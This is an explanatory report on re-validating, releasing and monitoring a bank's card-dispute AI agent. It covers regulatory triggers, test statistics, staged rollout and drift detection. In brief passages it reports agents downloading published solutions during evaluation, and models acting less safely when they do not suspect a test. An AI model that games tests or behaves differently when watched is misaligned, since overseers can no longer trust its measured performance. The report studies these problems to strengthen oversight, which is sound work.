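Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays and wants to support another brand of X-ray machine later. Its plan might require the software to find at least 95% of the fractures in 500 new images from that machine, without raising more false alarms than before (these figures are invented). If the software finds 96% and meets the other criteria, the company can release the update. If it finds 93%, the plan does not authorise the release, and the company cannot lower the limit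 to 92% after seeing the result and still rely on the plan.

Changes under such a plan must keep the device within its intended use. Suppose a clinic's agent drafts replies to adults who describe their symptoms, and a nurse decides what to send. If the developer wanted the agent to decide by itself which children need to see a doctor, the plan would not cover the change, because the agent would have a new task and new patients. The drafting version may not have been a regulated device, since the law exempts some software that supports a professional's own judgement. In that case, the new version could need authorisation for the first time.

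The hypothetical bank could use this method without waiting for a regulator. Before adding small businesses, it could write down which groups it expects to add, which disputes the agent may handle for each group, and which tests the agent must pass first. A plan for adding restaurants after shops could be short if their disputes are similar. But the bank should follow the FDA's limit and not include a change from drafting to deciding in any such plan.

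The main difference is that an FDA reviewer outside the company approves the plan, whereas the bank would rely on its own staff. They could use the standard that SR 26-2 calls "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. A validation team that can object to a launch but can't delay it doesn't meet this standard. The agencies wrote it for conventional models, but it is just as useful for an agent.

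### Which changes set off a duty

The table compares the formal triggers for a new assessment. The first column of rules covers the two US banking documents, and the EU column applies only to systems that are already high-risk and subject to the EU duties.

| Change | Agent under US bank guidance | High-risk system in the EU | US medical device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New group, same task | No fixed duty | New assessment if the change was unplanned and alters the purpose or affects compliance | New submission if it greatly changes the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a plan covers it |
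| Drafting becomes deciding | No fixed duty, but the OCC suggests reassessing after a material change | New assessment likely, unless the original one planned for the change | New or first submission likely |
| Supplier updates the model | No fixed duty | New assessment if the update was unplanned and affects compliance | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a plan covers it |
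| Different cases arrive, system unchanged | No fixed duty | No new assessment for this alone, but the provider must monitor and correct | No new submission for this alone, but the maker must report serious incidents |

The formal triggers work best for changes that a company decides to make and are weakest in the last row, where the old evidence stops applying even though the company has done nothing. The monitoring advice in SR 26-2 addresses this problem, but it isn't binding and doesn't cover agents. A bank that waits for a legal trigger could spend months relying on a success rate measured on customers it no longer mainly serves.

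### The dispute over fixed duties

Supporters of flexibility argue that fixed duties waste effort on the wrong systems and discourage useful ones. SR 11-7 was written for statistical models that give the same output each time. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion column critical of the guidance that replaced it, concedes that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models slowed careful deployment. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance because it left more room for innovation.

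A calendar is a poor guide to when an agent needs testing. Suppose the hypothetical bank validates its agent every January and adds small businesses in February. If it waits for the next scheduled test, the agent handles small-business disputes for about 11 months. At 100 a day, that is roughly 33,000 disputes. The case-mix calculation predicts 103 more failures per 1,000 than in the consumer test, or about 3,400 more in all. The bank would also repeat the full test every January for another agent whose model, customers and policy had not changed.

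This argument is weaker against the old guidance than it may seem, because the annual review could simply confirm that the earlier validation was still good enough, and material changes needed validation whenever they occurred. A bank that repeated every test each year did more than the guidance required, although its examiners may have encouraged it.

The American Banker column objects that the agencies removed a framework unsuited to AI agents without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance limits. When several agents work together, each one's output becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake that passes through all of them. The column also argues that a written policy is only an instruction, and that a bank needs evidence that people follow it.

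Its figures are weaker than its argument. It reports that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but there was very little generative AI in 2021 that could have led to lawsuits. A Deloitte survey is more relevant. It found that close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. This suggests many companies would use their freedom badly, or at least before they were ready. But the survey covers companies in general and doesn't show that a legal duty to re-validate would have prepared them better.

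Guidance can also have more force than its label implies. The column notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The column predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test and challenge their agents, whatever the new text is called. The questions that Reuters' sources described in October and the OCC's framework both support this prediction. But the agencies have now promised in writing not to criticise a bank for departing from SR 26-2, so banks may feel less pressure than they did under the old guidance.

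Torys' *OSFI Updates And Expands Scope Of Guideline E-23 For AI Governance* (2025) describes a revised guideline from Canada's financial supervisor, effective 1 May 2027. The guideline defines a model as any method that processes input data to generate results, and it expressly includes AI. It covers every model whose risk is more than negligible, including those from outside suppliers. The card-dispute agent would almost certainly count as a model in Canada, while in the United States it falls outside the model guidance. The dispute over whether broader expectations prevent failures or mainly add paperwork currently rests on arguments about incentives, but comparing banks in the two countries after 2027 might eventually provide evidence.

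Those incentives are a problem for a purely flexible approach, because someone has to decide whether a change is "material", and the manager who wants to open the agent to small businesses has a reason to call it minor. A fixed list of triggers takes that decision away from the manager, though no list will include every important change. Reassessing on fixed dates seems much less useful, except to catch changes that nobody noticed.

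The hypothetical bank can therefore make a small part of the process compulsory and leave the rest to judgement. It would require a written reassessment whenever the agent gets a new customer group, more authority, a changed policy, or a new model or tool, or when live conditions go beyond the tested limits. Someone who doesn't benefit from the launch should sign the reassessment. The bank could conclude in it that the old evidence is still sufficient, as long as it gives its reasons.

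The bank should also keep enough information to reconstruct each decision, including the model version, the policy, the tool calls and any approval by staff. The OCC suggests steps a bank can take after a failure, such as identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each and having someone independently check that the repair is complete. If the bank discovers in June that an update in March made the agent refuse valid disputes, it can use these records to find the affected customers without waiting for them to complain again.

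## How much to retest and how to release in stages

The bank may conclude in a written reassessment that the old results are still good enough, but it needs a way to check that conclusion. The easiest check is to reweight the old results to match the new mix of cases, as in the calculation that gave a predicted success rate of 83.1% for small businesses. This requires no new tests, but it works only if the right answers haven't changed and the old test included enough cases of every kind the agent will now handle.

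### When reweighting works

Reweighting a test's results to match the full data can change the score greatly. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests how well language models spot money laundering, using a reduced data set that keeps every illicit transaction from a much larger one but only a sample of the legitimate ones. It reports F1, which combines the share of flagged transactions that are illicit with the share of illicit transactions that the model flags. On one version of the test, GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 of 46.4%. Weighting the results to match the full data, where only 0.12% of transactions are illicit, reduced its F1 to 0.236%, slightly below the 0.246% it would have scored by flagging every transaction.

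Weighting also changed which model came first on that version, though it doesn't always. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of a general-knowledge test taken by 15 models, which changed the models' scores but not their ranking. A bank choosing between two agents can't tell in advance whether weighting will change their order, so it should weight the results before comparing them.

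Reweighting doesn't help with cases whose right answer has changed, or with kinds of cases that nobody tested. Suppose 8% of small-business disputes concern a charge by the firm's own employee, which never came up among consumers. If the agent succeeds on 83.1% of the rest, its overall success rate could be anything from 76.5% to 84.5%, and only testing it on the employee disputes will narrow that range.

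### How many cases are enough

The 60% success rate on complex disputes comes from only 50 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. Among consumers, complex disputes were 5% of the total, so moving from one end of the interval to the other changes overall success by only 1.3 points. When they are 30% of the total, the same move changes it by almost eight points, from 79% to 87%.

The uncertainty in the simple and moderate rates counts too. The margin of error for a reweighted result is approximately

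1.96 × √(w₁²s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + w₂²s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ + w₃²s₃(1 − s₃)/n₃)

where n is the number of tested cases of each kind. This gives 1.5 points either side for the consumer mix and 4.4 for the small-business mix. The bank's 1,000 consumer disputes are therefore worth about as much, for this purpose, as 285 small-business disputes chosen at random. Even that assumes the success rates carry over to the new customers.

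To measure a success rate near 60% to within five points either side, the bank needs 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05², or about 370 complex disputes from small businesses. Using 370 complex disputes instead of the original 50 would also reduce the margin on the overall rate from 4.4 points to 2.1. Selecting complex disputes deliberately requires fewer disputes than random sampling, which would take more than 1,200 small-business disputes to yield 370 complex ones.

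Testing for rare errors takes far more cases. By the zero-error bound used earlier for high-stakes decisions, a bank needs about 30,000 independent cases without a serious error to show at 95% confidence that such errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. At 100 small-business disputes a day, that takes 300 days. One serious error during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases. Even the 0.03% limit for $20,000 decisions would take about 10,000 error-free cases. Few banks will run such a test before a release, so protection against the rarest errors has to come mostly from limits on what the agent can do.

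### Rerunning an agent that has not changed

An agent can fail a case today that it passed yesterday. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test built on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over a whole test removes much of this variation, but not all of it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks and found that the score from a single pass through the set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the pass. Setting the model to always choose its most likely next word did not remove the variation.

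Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured what this does to comparisons. A harness is the software around a model, including its instructions, its tools and the way it trims a long conversation. They ran seven models in three commercial or open-source harnesses on programming tasks, then ran many of the same combinations again with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, these were the median shares of tasks that went from pass to fail or the reverse:

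| What differed between the two runs | Tasks whose result changed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Without the first row, a developer would probably have attributed the changes in the second row to the new harness. That mistake is easy to make. With one model on 445 easier tasks, for example, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, one harness trailed another by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs combined, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

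Some differences were real. One harness did not continue responses that hit the length limit, and it trailed by eight to nine points with a model that often wrote long responses. With another model, the same harness led another harness by 14 points on the hard tasks. So a bank can't assume that a software change that was harmless with one model will be harmless with the next.

When the bank tests the unchanged agent on small-business disputes, it should rerun a few hundred of the old consumer disputes in the same week as a control. If the agent again succeeds on about 93% of the consumer disputes, the lower success rate among small businesses has something to do with the move. If the consumer result has dropped to 88%, something else has changed, such as the supplier's model or the speed of the account system, and that change also affects the small-business result.

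Testing more cases reduces uncertainty more than rerunning the same ones. Suppose 13% of the bank's complex disputes would change result on a rerun, as in Liu and Han's hard tasks. Running the same 50 disputes five times each would reduce the margin of error on the 60% from 13.6 points to only 12.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from which disputes happened to be in the test. Running 250 different disputes once each would take the same number of runs and reduce it to 6.1. Repeats are worth doing when the bank wants to know whether the agent handles a particular case reliably.

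### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the bank adds an instruction to ask small businesses who made the disputed charge. It runs the original and the new version on the same 400 small-business disputes, with these invented results:

| Original version | New version | Disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 318 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 12 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 30 |
| Fails | Fails | 40 |

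Success rises from 82.5% to 87.0%. Only the 42 disputes with different results help show which version is better. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 42 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than 1% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Liu and Han also used. The gain is 4.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.1 points either way. If the bank had run the versions on two separate sets of 400 disputes, the margin would have been 5.0 points, and the same gain could have been due to chance.

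Even with pairing, a very small test can easily miss a real difference. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 hard tasks, a true difference of 13 points would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a true difference of five points would do so four times in five.

The rerun also helps the bank examine the 12 new failures. If the original version, run twice, also changes its result on about 40 disputes, many of the 12 may be due to chance. The bank can run those 12 disputes several more times on both versions. It should do the same with the 30 gains, since some of them will also be due to chance.

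### Why a higher score isn't enough

Developers often make many small changes to an agent and keep the ones that seem to help. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that does this automatically. The system rewrites the agent's instructions over several rounds without changing the model. In each round, it drafts competing edits, scores them on practice tasks without seeing the official answers, and picks the best. That edit replaces the current version only if it passes a gate.

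The researchers tested the gate on 236 office tasks in five areas, including calendars and staff records. Average accuracy was 65.81% with no edits and 66.46% with gated edits. When they removed the gate, so that the winner of each round went into use regardless, accuracy fell to 56.11%, and three of the five areas got worse. The gate helped almost entirely by preventing damage, since the gated edits raised accuracy by less than a point.

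The rule requires the net gain to exceed the total loss on tasks that got worse, so the gains must be more than twice the losses. The bank's new version would pass, because 30 is more than twice 12. A version that fixed 20 disputes and broke 12 would be rejected, even though it would raise the overall success rate. The rule makes sense when some gains are due to luck, and when customers mind losing a service that worked more than they value gaining a new one.

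A bank can't use this rule alone, because it lets enough gains offset any loss. Liu and colleagues point out that the receiving organisation may need a particular obligation, such as one of the contract's hard rules, to hold regardless of improvements elsewhere. They also propose comparing every new version with the same fixed reference. If the bank compares each version only with the previous one, five successive one-point losses could each pass as too small to matter.

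Trying many versions on one test can also make the reported accuracy too high. On a separate set of 43 calendar tasks, Zhang and colleagues report 80.80% accuracy for the last of five configurations they tried, while the five averaged 77.09%. All five beat the competing methods, so the main finding holds, but 77% may be a better estimate of the accuracy a new user would see. The bank should keep some disputes away from the developers until they have settled on a version, then test that version on those disputes once.

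### Retesting everything or only what the change affects

A full retest is slow and expensive, and some teams change their agents every day. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent at Meta that answers employees' questions about data. The agent's main test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The paper used 574 past runs to check how closely scores on part of the test could predict the full score.

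With 200 questions, a method that picks each question based on the previous answers was off by an average of 1.03 points. A fixed set of 200, spread evenly from easy to hard, was off by 1.40, and a random set by 1.79. Meta adopted fixed sets because they were simpler to run.

They also tried carrying over old results. If a question had passed or failed almost every time in the previous week, they assumed the same result and ran only the others. This was less accurate than random sampling. When they ran about 69% of the questions, the average error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random 67%. The method also never runs questions that have always passed, where a new fault would be most surprising.

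These results concern routine updates, where the questions stayed the same, so they don't show that 200 old cases can stand in for new customers. A good estimate of the total can also miss a fault that affects only one kind of case, which is why a small general sample needs to be paired with a targeted test.

The idea behind targeted testing is to run the cases that a change is most likely to affect. *CASPER* (2026) does this by sorting test cases into groups that behave alike and using the agent's logs to rank the groups. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, starts from the possible harm. The framework came partly from work on an assistant in clinical-research software, and it names six risks:

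- factual errors
- harmful or out-of-scope advice
- leaks of private data
- bias
- instability after changes
- misuse

Each risk gets its own tests, such as a fixed set of questions with known answers to check for factual errors and a collection of hostile prompts to check for misuse.

In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) present a framework for validating agents in drug development. Most of them work for companies in that business. The depth of validation, and the events that call for more of it, depend on much the same factors as the OCC's tiers: autonomy, reversibility, transparency and the possible effect on patients. The framework rates an agent by what it could reach through its tools and credentials if a control failed. Human review does not lower that initial rating, since the review is itself a control that needs testing.

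Their interviews with 18 specialists also produced a good argument against testing only the part that changed. An agent that ranks hospitals for a clinical trial may read the trial's requirements correctly and retrieve the right enrolment history. But if the step that combines the two leaves out each hospital's current capacity, the ranking will be misleading even though tests of the separate parts would all pass.

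Neither framework comes with evidence that it catches more faults than a simpler approach. Little research addresses the question. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and found 105 that dealt mainly with behaviour but only 14 on whether results stay valid over time.

A reasonable compromise is to run the affected cases in full and a sample of the rest. For the bank, that might mean:

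| Change | Run in full | Run a sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New wording for refusal letters | Disputes that end in refusal | All other disputes |
| New questions for small businesses | All small-business disputes | Consumer disputes |
| Higher limit on credits | Disputes that could end in a large wrong credit, the software limits and the staff reviews | Small disputes |
| New model from the supplier | Everything | |

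The random sample of supposedly unaffected cases is meant to catch effects that nobody expected. If a change broke 5% of those cases, a sample of 60 would include at least one broken case 95% of the time. To tell it apart from ordinary failures, the bank has to run the old version on the same 60 cases and repeat any case whose result differs. If the bank can't say which cases a change affects, Liu and colleagues recommend retesting everything.

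### The order of release

Tests before release use old or invented cases, so the bank finds out how the agent handles live ones by giving it more authority a step at a time. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer systems, describes an order that suits the bank too. The agent first works through past cases, then watches live ones without being able to change anything, then acts with a person's approval, and only then acts alone within limits. Each move to the next step depends on how the agent handled the authority it already had, so an agent with a more capable model still goes through every step.

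In a **replay of past cases**, the bank runs the agent on disputes that staff have already settled, rebuilt as the scenarios described earlier. The bank must hide the outcomes from the agent, which could otherwise open the old case files and copy the staff's decisions. When Liu and Han gave their agents web access in early runs, 71% of attempts with some of the models downloaded the published solution, and they discarded those runs. Replay is cheap and repeatable, but it can't reveal problems that began after the files were closed.

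In a **shadow run**, the agent works on real disputes as they arrive, while staff make the decisions and nobody acts on its output. At 100 small-business disputes a day, the bank would see 370 complex ones in under two weeks. If the agent instead handled 10% of the disputes live, it would take four months to see as many.

Problems often show up quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a working agent's output for signs of made-up text. On its first day in shadow mode, it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. This is good evidence that the false alarms had stopped, but not that the monitor would catch a real fault in live use, because none occurred during that time.

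A shadow run can't show how customers react to the agent. It also makes the agent look better than it is, because an experienced employee asks the questions and the agent only reads the answers. If the employee gets an owner to mention that a former worker made the charge, the agent may reach the right decision using a fact it would never have asked about. The run doesn't test the agent's actions either, so it would miss errors such as opening a dispute twice after a time-out. Where the agent and the employee disagree, either may be wrong, so someone has to review a sample of cases without knowing which decision was the agent's.

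Real cases also have the advantage over invented ones that models may be less likely to recognize them as tests. Models can sometimes detect a test, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that they may then behave differently from how they would in use. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since obviously dangerous tasks could both look like tests and prompt more care.

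**A small share with human approval.** The agent now talks to some customers itself, and an employee must approve each decision before it takes effect. This is the first stage that shows whether customers answer its questions, give up or ask for a person. Software should choose which disputes the agent handles at random, so that staff don't pick the easy ones.

The results measure how the agent and its reviewers perform together. *READY or Not* (2026) treats the rules for human involvement as part of the system, fixes them, and then tests the combination on held-out cases. A good combined result can't justify removing the approval step, so the bank should score the agent's proposals before anyone corrects them. The combined result also can't show how reviewers will cope with five times as many cases.

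**A larger share of disputes with less staff approval.** The agent decides routine disputes alone, up to a fixed credit limit, and staff check a sample afterwards. The bank learns about queues, handovers and the mistakes the agent makes when staff don't approve its decisions first. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) recommends a randomised comparison at this stage if the organisation can manage one. The bank could randomly send half the disputes to the agent and half to staff, or switch its regional teams to the agent on different dates in a random order. Even a month-long comparison can't show how the agent performs in another season, and it reveals little about very rare errors.

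### Pass and stop rules

The bank should write down the conditions for moving on, and for stopping, before each stage begins, as in the FDA's change plans. MetaRoute-Bench's examples include a minimum success rate, a maximum response time, and limits on cost and on tool failures. It also asks for results by type of work. A possible plan for the small businesses, with invented limits, is:

| Stage | Disputes | Move on if | Stop if |
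| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | 370 complex and 230 others | The 95% interval for complex disputes stays above 50% | Any serious error occurs |
| Shadow run | About 1,300 over 13 days | Success is within 3 points of the replay result, weighted to the same mix | The agent proposes a serious error |
| 10% share with approval | 200 over 20 days | Fewer than 45 proposals fail, and reviewers catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors | The 45th proposal fails, or a serious error gets past a reviewer |
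| 50% share, routine cases decided alone | 1,500 over 30 days | Success is at least 80%, with no customer group below 70% | Any serious error occurs |

The limit of 45 failures in 200 disputes comes from calculating how often the agent would reach it at different success rates. If the agent's true success rate is 83.1%, the bank should expect about 34 failures, and the agent would reach 45 by chance about one time in 40. If the rate has fallen to 76%, the agent would reach 45 about seven times in ten. A lower limit would stop more bad agents but also more good ones. The bank can choose either limit, as long as it chooses before seeing the results.

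The bank should also decide in advance when it will check the results. If it checks repeatedly and declares success at the first good result, it will be wrong too often. With five checks of growing data, a test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 14% of the time. Repeated checks are less of a problem when deciding whether to stop early for safety, because the bank would rather halt a good agent than leave a dangerous one running.

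An agent that passes the last stage may still cause rare harm. After 1,500 disputes without a serious error, the true error rate could be as high as 0.2%, or one in 500. That may be acceptable for $200 disputes but not for $20,000 ones, so the credit limit should not rise just because the agent handles a larger share of cases.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that every trial with live cases needs a named authority who can stop it. At the bank, the employee on duty at night should also be able to stop the trial without first calling the manager who wants the launch. Restoring the previous version does not recover money that customers have already withdrawn or retract a refusal letter. The stop procedure therefore has to specify who takes over the open disputes, who looks for customers the agent has already harmed, and how soon the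 bank will contact them.

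## Monitoring after the move and deciding when to stop

The final stage of the bank's release plan lasts 30 days. After that, the customers, the supplier's model and the bank's own rules will keep changing, so the bank has to keep measuring the agent's work and decide in advance which results would make it limit or stop the agent.

There is little settled practice to copy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on a review of 87 papers and the views of more than 200 workshop participants. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, cases with known right answers, and thresholds for action. Some didn't know what to do when a monitor found something unusual, or who had the authority to act. The report lists these problems without recommending a method. It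 divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still does its job, its infrastructure, its dealings with people, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. The bank's dispute department can monitor for itself whether the agent still does its job and how it deals with people, but it will need colleagues' help with most of the other areas.

### Signals in the order they appear

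| Signal | When it appears | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of case arriving | Same day | More complex disputes, a new language, one merchant's mass error | A changed rule, or a new fault on familiar cases |
| Tool calls and run length | Same day | Repeated searches, failing tools, skipped steps | A wrong decision reached through the usual steps |
| Handovers and repeat contacts | Days to two weeks | Cases the agent can't finish, answers that solved nothing | Credits paid in error, customers who give up |
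| Audited correctness | Weeks | Wrong decisions that nobody complains about | Rare errors, and problems in small groups |
| Complaints, reversals and losses | Weeks to months | Harm that customers or the bank have felt | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

The bank can easily count the kinds of case that arrive, but it shouldn't treat every change in the mix as a problem. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) separates harmful changes from benign ones. In one of its examples, a model sorts items into two classes, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. The model remains accurate because the two classes are so easy to tell apart. Similarly, if simple disputes rose from 30% to 50% of the bank's small-business cases and complex ones fell to 20%, the predicted success rate would rise from 83.1% to 87.5%. The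 bank should therefore put each week's mix into the case-mix formula and investigate when the predicted success rate falls, rather than whenever the mix changes.

A changed rule causes the opposite problem. When the bank extends its deadline from 60 to 90 days, the same disputes keep arriving, so a monitor that checks only the cases won't detect an agent that still applies the old deadline. The bank can instead check whether an expected change appears. Refusals of disputes filed between day 61 and day 90 should drop sharply on the day the new policy starts. If they don't, the bank will be able to see that in the logs within days.

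The number of tool calls and the length of runs can reveal a fault before it affects the success rate, as with the playbook that more than doubled an agent's tool calls while accuracy hardly changed. A drop in either can also be a sign of a fault, because an agent that stops checking who is entitled to raise a dispute will finish sooner and look more efficient.

Handovers are harder to interpret. A rise may mean that the cases are harder or that a new model is more cautious, and a fall may mean that the agent has stopped recognising cases it should pass on. Participants in the NIST workshops also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are pressed to improve it. If a manager has a target for fewer handovers, developers can meet it by telling the agent to hand over fewer cases. To tell these explanations apart, the bank has to audit some of the cases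 the agent kept.

Complaints help find failures, but they are a poor measure of how often failures happen. One workshop participant warned that customers tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A shop owner who is wrongly told it is too late to file a dispute may believe it, and a customer who receives an undeserved credit has no reason to complain.

### How long a failure can go unnoticed

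Suppose the agent now handles 1,000 disputes a week from consumers and businesses, and 5% of them come from accountants writing for their clients. The agent fails on 7% of disputes in every group until a change to one of its tools raises the rate for accountants' disputes to 14%.

The overall failure rate rises only from 7% to 7.35%, which the bank would probably take for chance. It has to look at the accountants separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, it needs about

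((1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93) + 0.84 × √(0.14 × 0.86)) / 0.07)² ≈ 104

audited cases. The first square root reflects the chance variation at the old failure rate and the second the variation at the new one. The 0.07 in the denominator is the size of the increase.

Accountants bring 50 disputes a week. If the bank audits one case in ten, it checks five of theirs a week, so collecting 104 audited cases takes about 21 weeks. By then the agent will have failed on about 73 more of their disputes than it would have at the old rate. If the bank audits every dispute from accountants, it needs just over two weeks, and the additional failures fall to about seven.

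The bank can speed up detection among the accountants without adding audits. Auditing one case in ten across all groups takes 100 audits a week. The bank could use 50 of those for the accountants and 50 for everyone else. It would then detect a doubling of the accountants' failure rate in just over two weeks instead of 21. For everyone else taken together, the wait would rise from about one week to about two. To estimate the overall failure rate, the bank would have to weight each group's rate by its share of disputes, because accountants would make up half of the audits but only 5% of the disputes.

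The delay depends heavily on how much worse the agent gets:

| New failure rate among accountants | Audited cases needed | Weeks at five a week | Weeks at 50 a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.5% | 375 | 75 | 7.5 |
| 14% | 104 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 21% | 30 | 6 | 0.6 |

A bank that audits five cases a week has only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the smallest of these increases within a year. Even the 21-week figure is optimistic, because it leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the increase and holds only if an auditor can judge each dispute at once. If the right answer depends on a merchant's reply that takes six weeks, every delay in the table is six weeks longer.

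Watching more groups also lengthens the delay. If the bank watches ten groups and allows each a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Cutting each group's chance to 0.5% keeps the overall chance below 5%, but detecting a doubling then takes 184 audited cases instead of 104.

### Checking every week

The calculation assumes that the bank waits for 104 audits and tests the results once. A real monitoring team will check every week, which makes repeated testing a bigger problem than it was during the release. Over 50 checks, a conventional 5% test has about a 32% chance of giving at least one false alarm. If the checks continue indefinitely, a false alarm becomes almost certain. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may pay less attention to a real one.

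Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this with a sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm however often anyone looks. The bank first chooses how much extra failure it will tolerate. It then calculates two bounds:

1. From the original test, it works out the highest failure rate that the agent could reasonably have had before the change. This upper bound stays fixed.
2. From the audits so far, it works out the lowest failure rate that the agent could reasonably have now. It updates this lower bound after each audit or each batch.

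The alarm goes off when the lower bound on the present error rate exceeds the upper bound on the past error rate plus the tolerance. The formula for the lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the bank can check daily without raising the chance of a false alarm. The lower bound starts far below the measured rate and moves closer as audits accumulate. The method also works when the right answers arrive late or in batches.

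The choice of formula affects the alarm level. The bank's original test found 66 failures in 1,000 consumer disputes. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple formula that works for any bounded measure, gives an upper bound of 10.9% with 97.5% confidence. Adding a tolerance of three points would set the alarm level at 13.9%, and an agent that failed on 14% of disputes might run for years without triggering it. An exact calculation for yes-or-no results gives an upper bound of about 8.3% and an alarm level of 11.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that adjust to how much the results vary, because these are tighter when failures are uncommon.

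When conditions change over time, the method tests the agent's average failure rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose the agent has failed on 7% of disputes for 40 weeks and then starts failing on 14%. A tolerance of three points sets the limit at 10%, and the true average doesn't pass that for another 30 weeks, even if the bank audits every case.

One remedy that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every point in time and raise the alarm when any test does. This finds recent changes sooner, but it no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, so the bank has to choose an acceptable average time between false alarms instead. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method and shows that it detects larger increases in harm sooner, on average. A simpler option is to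 restart the test every quarter. If each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of one or more in a year is at most 20%.

### Correcting an automated judge

Human audits are slow, so many companies have a language model judge the agent's work. A judge can read all 1,000 disputes each week, but reading more cases doesn't average out its errors. The judge described earlier missed almost every wrong database change, and a bank that relied on one like it could get a very precise estimate of how often the agent makes such changes that is still far too low.

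Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human checks to correct the judge. Staff check a random sample of cases that the judge has also scored, and the difference between the two shows how far off the judge is. In the version given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the calculation is

corrected rate = judge's rate on the other cases − (judge's rate on the checked cases − human rate on the checked cases)

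Suppose the judge finds failures in 11% of 1,000 disputes. Staff check another 100 and find 13 failures, while the judge finds 10 in the same 100. The judge's failure rate is three points too low on the checked cases, so the corrected rate is 11 + 3 = 14%.

The correction removes the bias on average, but it adds uncertainty. The paper's variance formula shows how useful a judge is. The examples below use invented judges and a true failure rate of 14%. Each judge scores 1,000 disputes, and staff check a further 100.

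| Judge | Share of failures it catches | Share of correct decisions it passes | Average failure rate it reports | 95% margin after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, only the 100 human checks | | | | 6.8 points |
| Weak | 30% | 95% | 8.5% | 7.5 points |
| Moderate | 60% | 97% | 11.0% | 5.9 points |
| Strong | 90% | 99% | 13.5% | 3.6 points |

100 human checks are about as informative with the strong judge as 350 would be alone, and with the moderate judge they are about as informative as 130. The bank would do better to ignore the weak judge and use only the human checks. A newer form of the method avoids this loss by giving a less reliable judge less weight.

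*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with a sequential test. The paper tries the method on a small question-answering model, with one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The questions were harder from step 200 onward, and the model's true average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with the human labels alone and at about step 500 with the judge added.

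The gain was modest, and most of the delay remained. It also depended on the judge: of the five tested, the weakest raised the alarm at step 509 on average, and the strongest, GPT-4.1, at step 450. The default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a bank that wanted at most 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm. In a separate test on images, a method that used no human labels never raised the alarm during the experiment, although the true error rate had passed the limit. This is a reason for the bank to keep some human audits, however good its judge seems.

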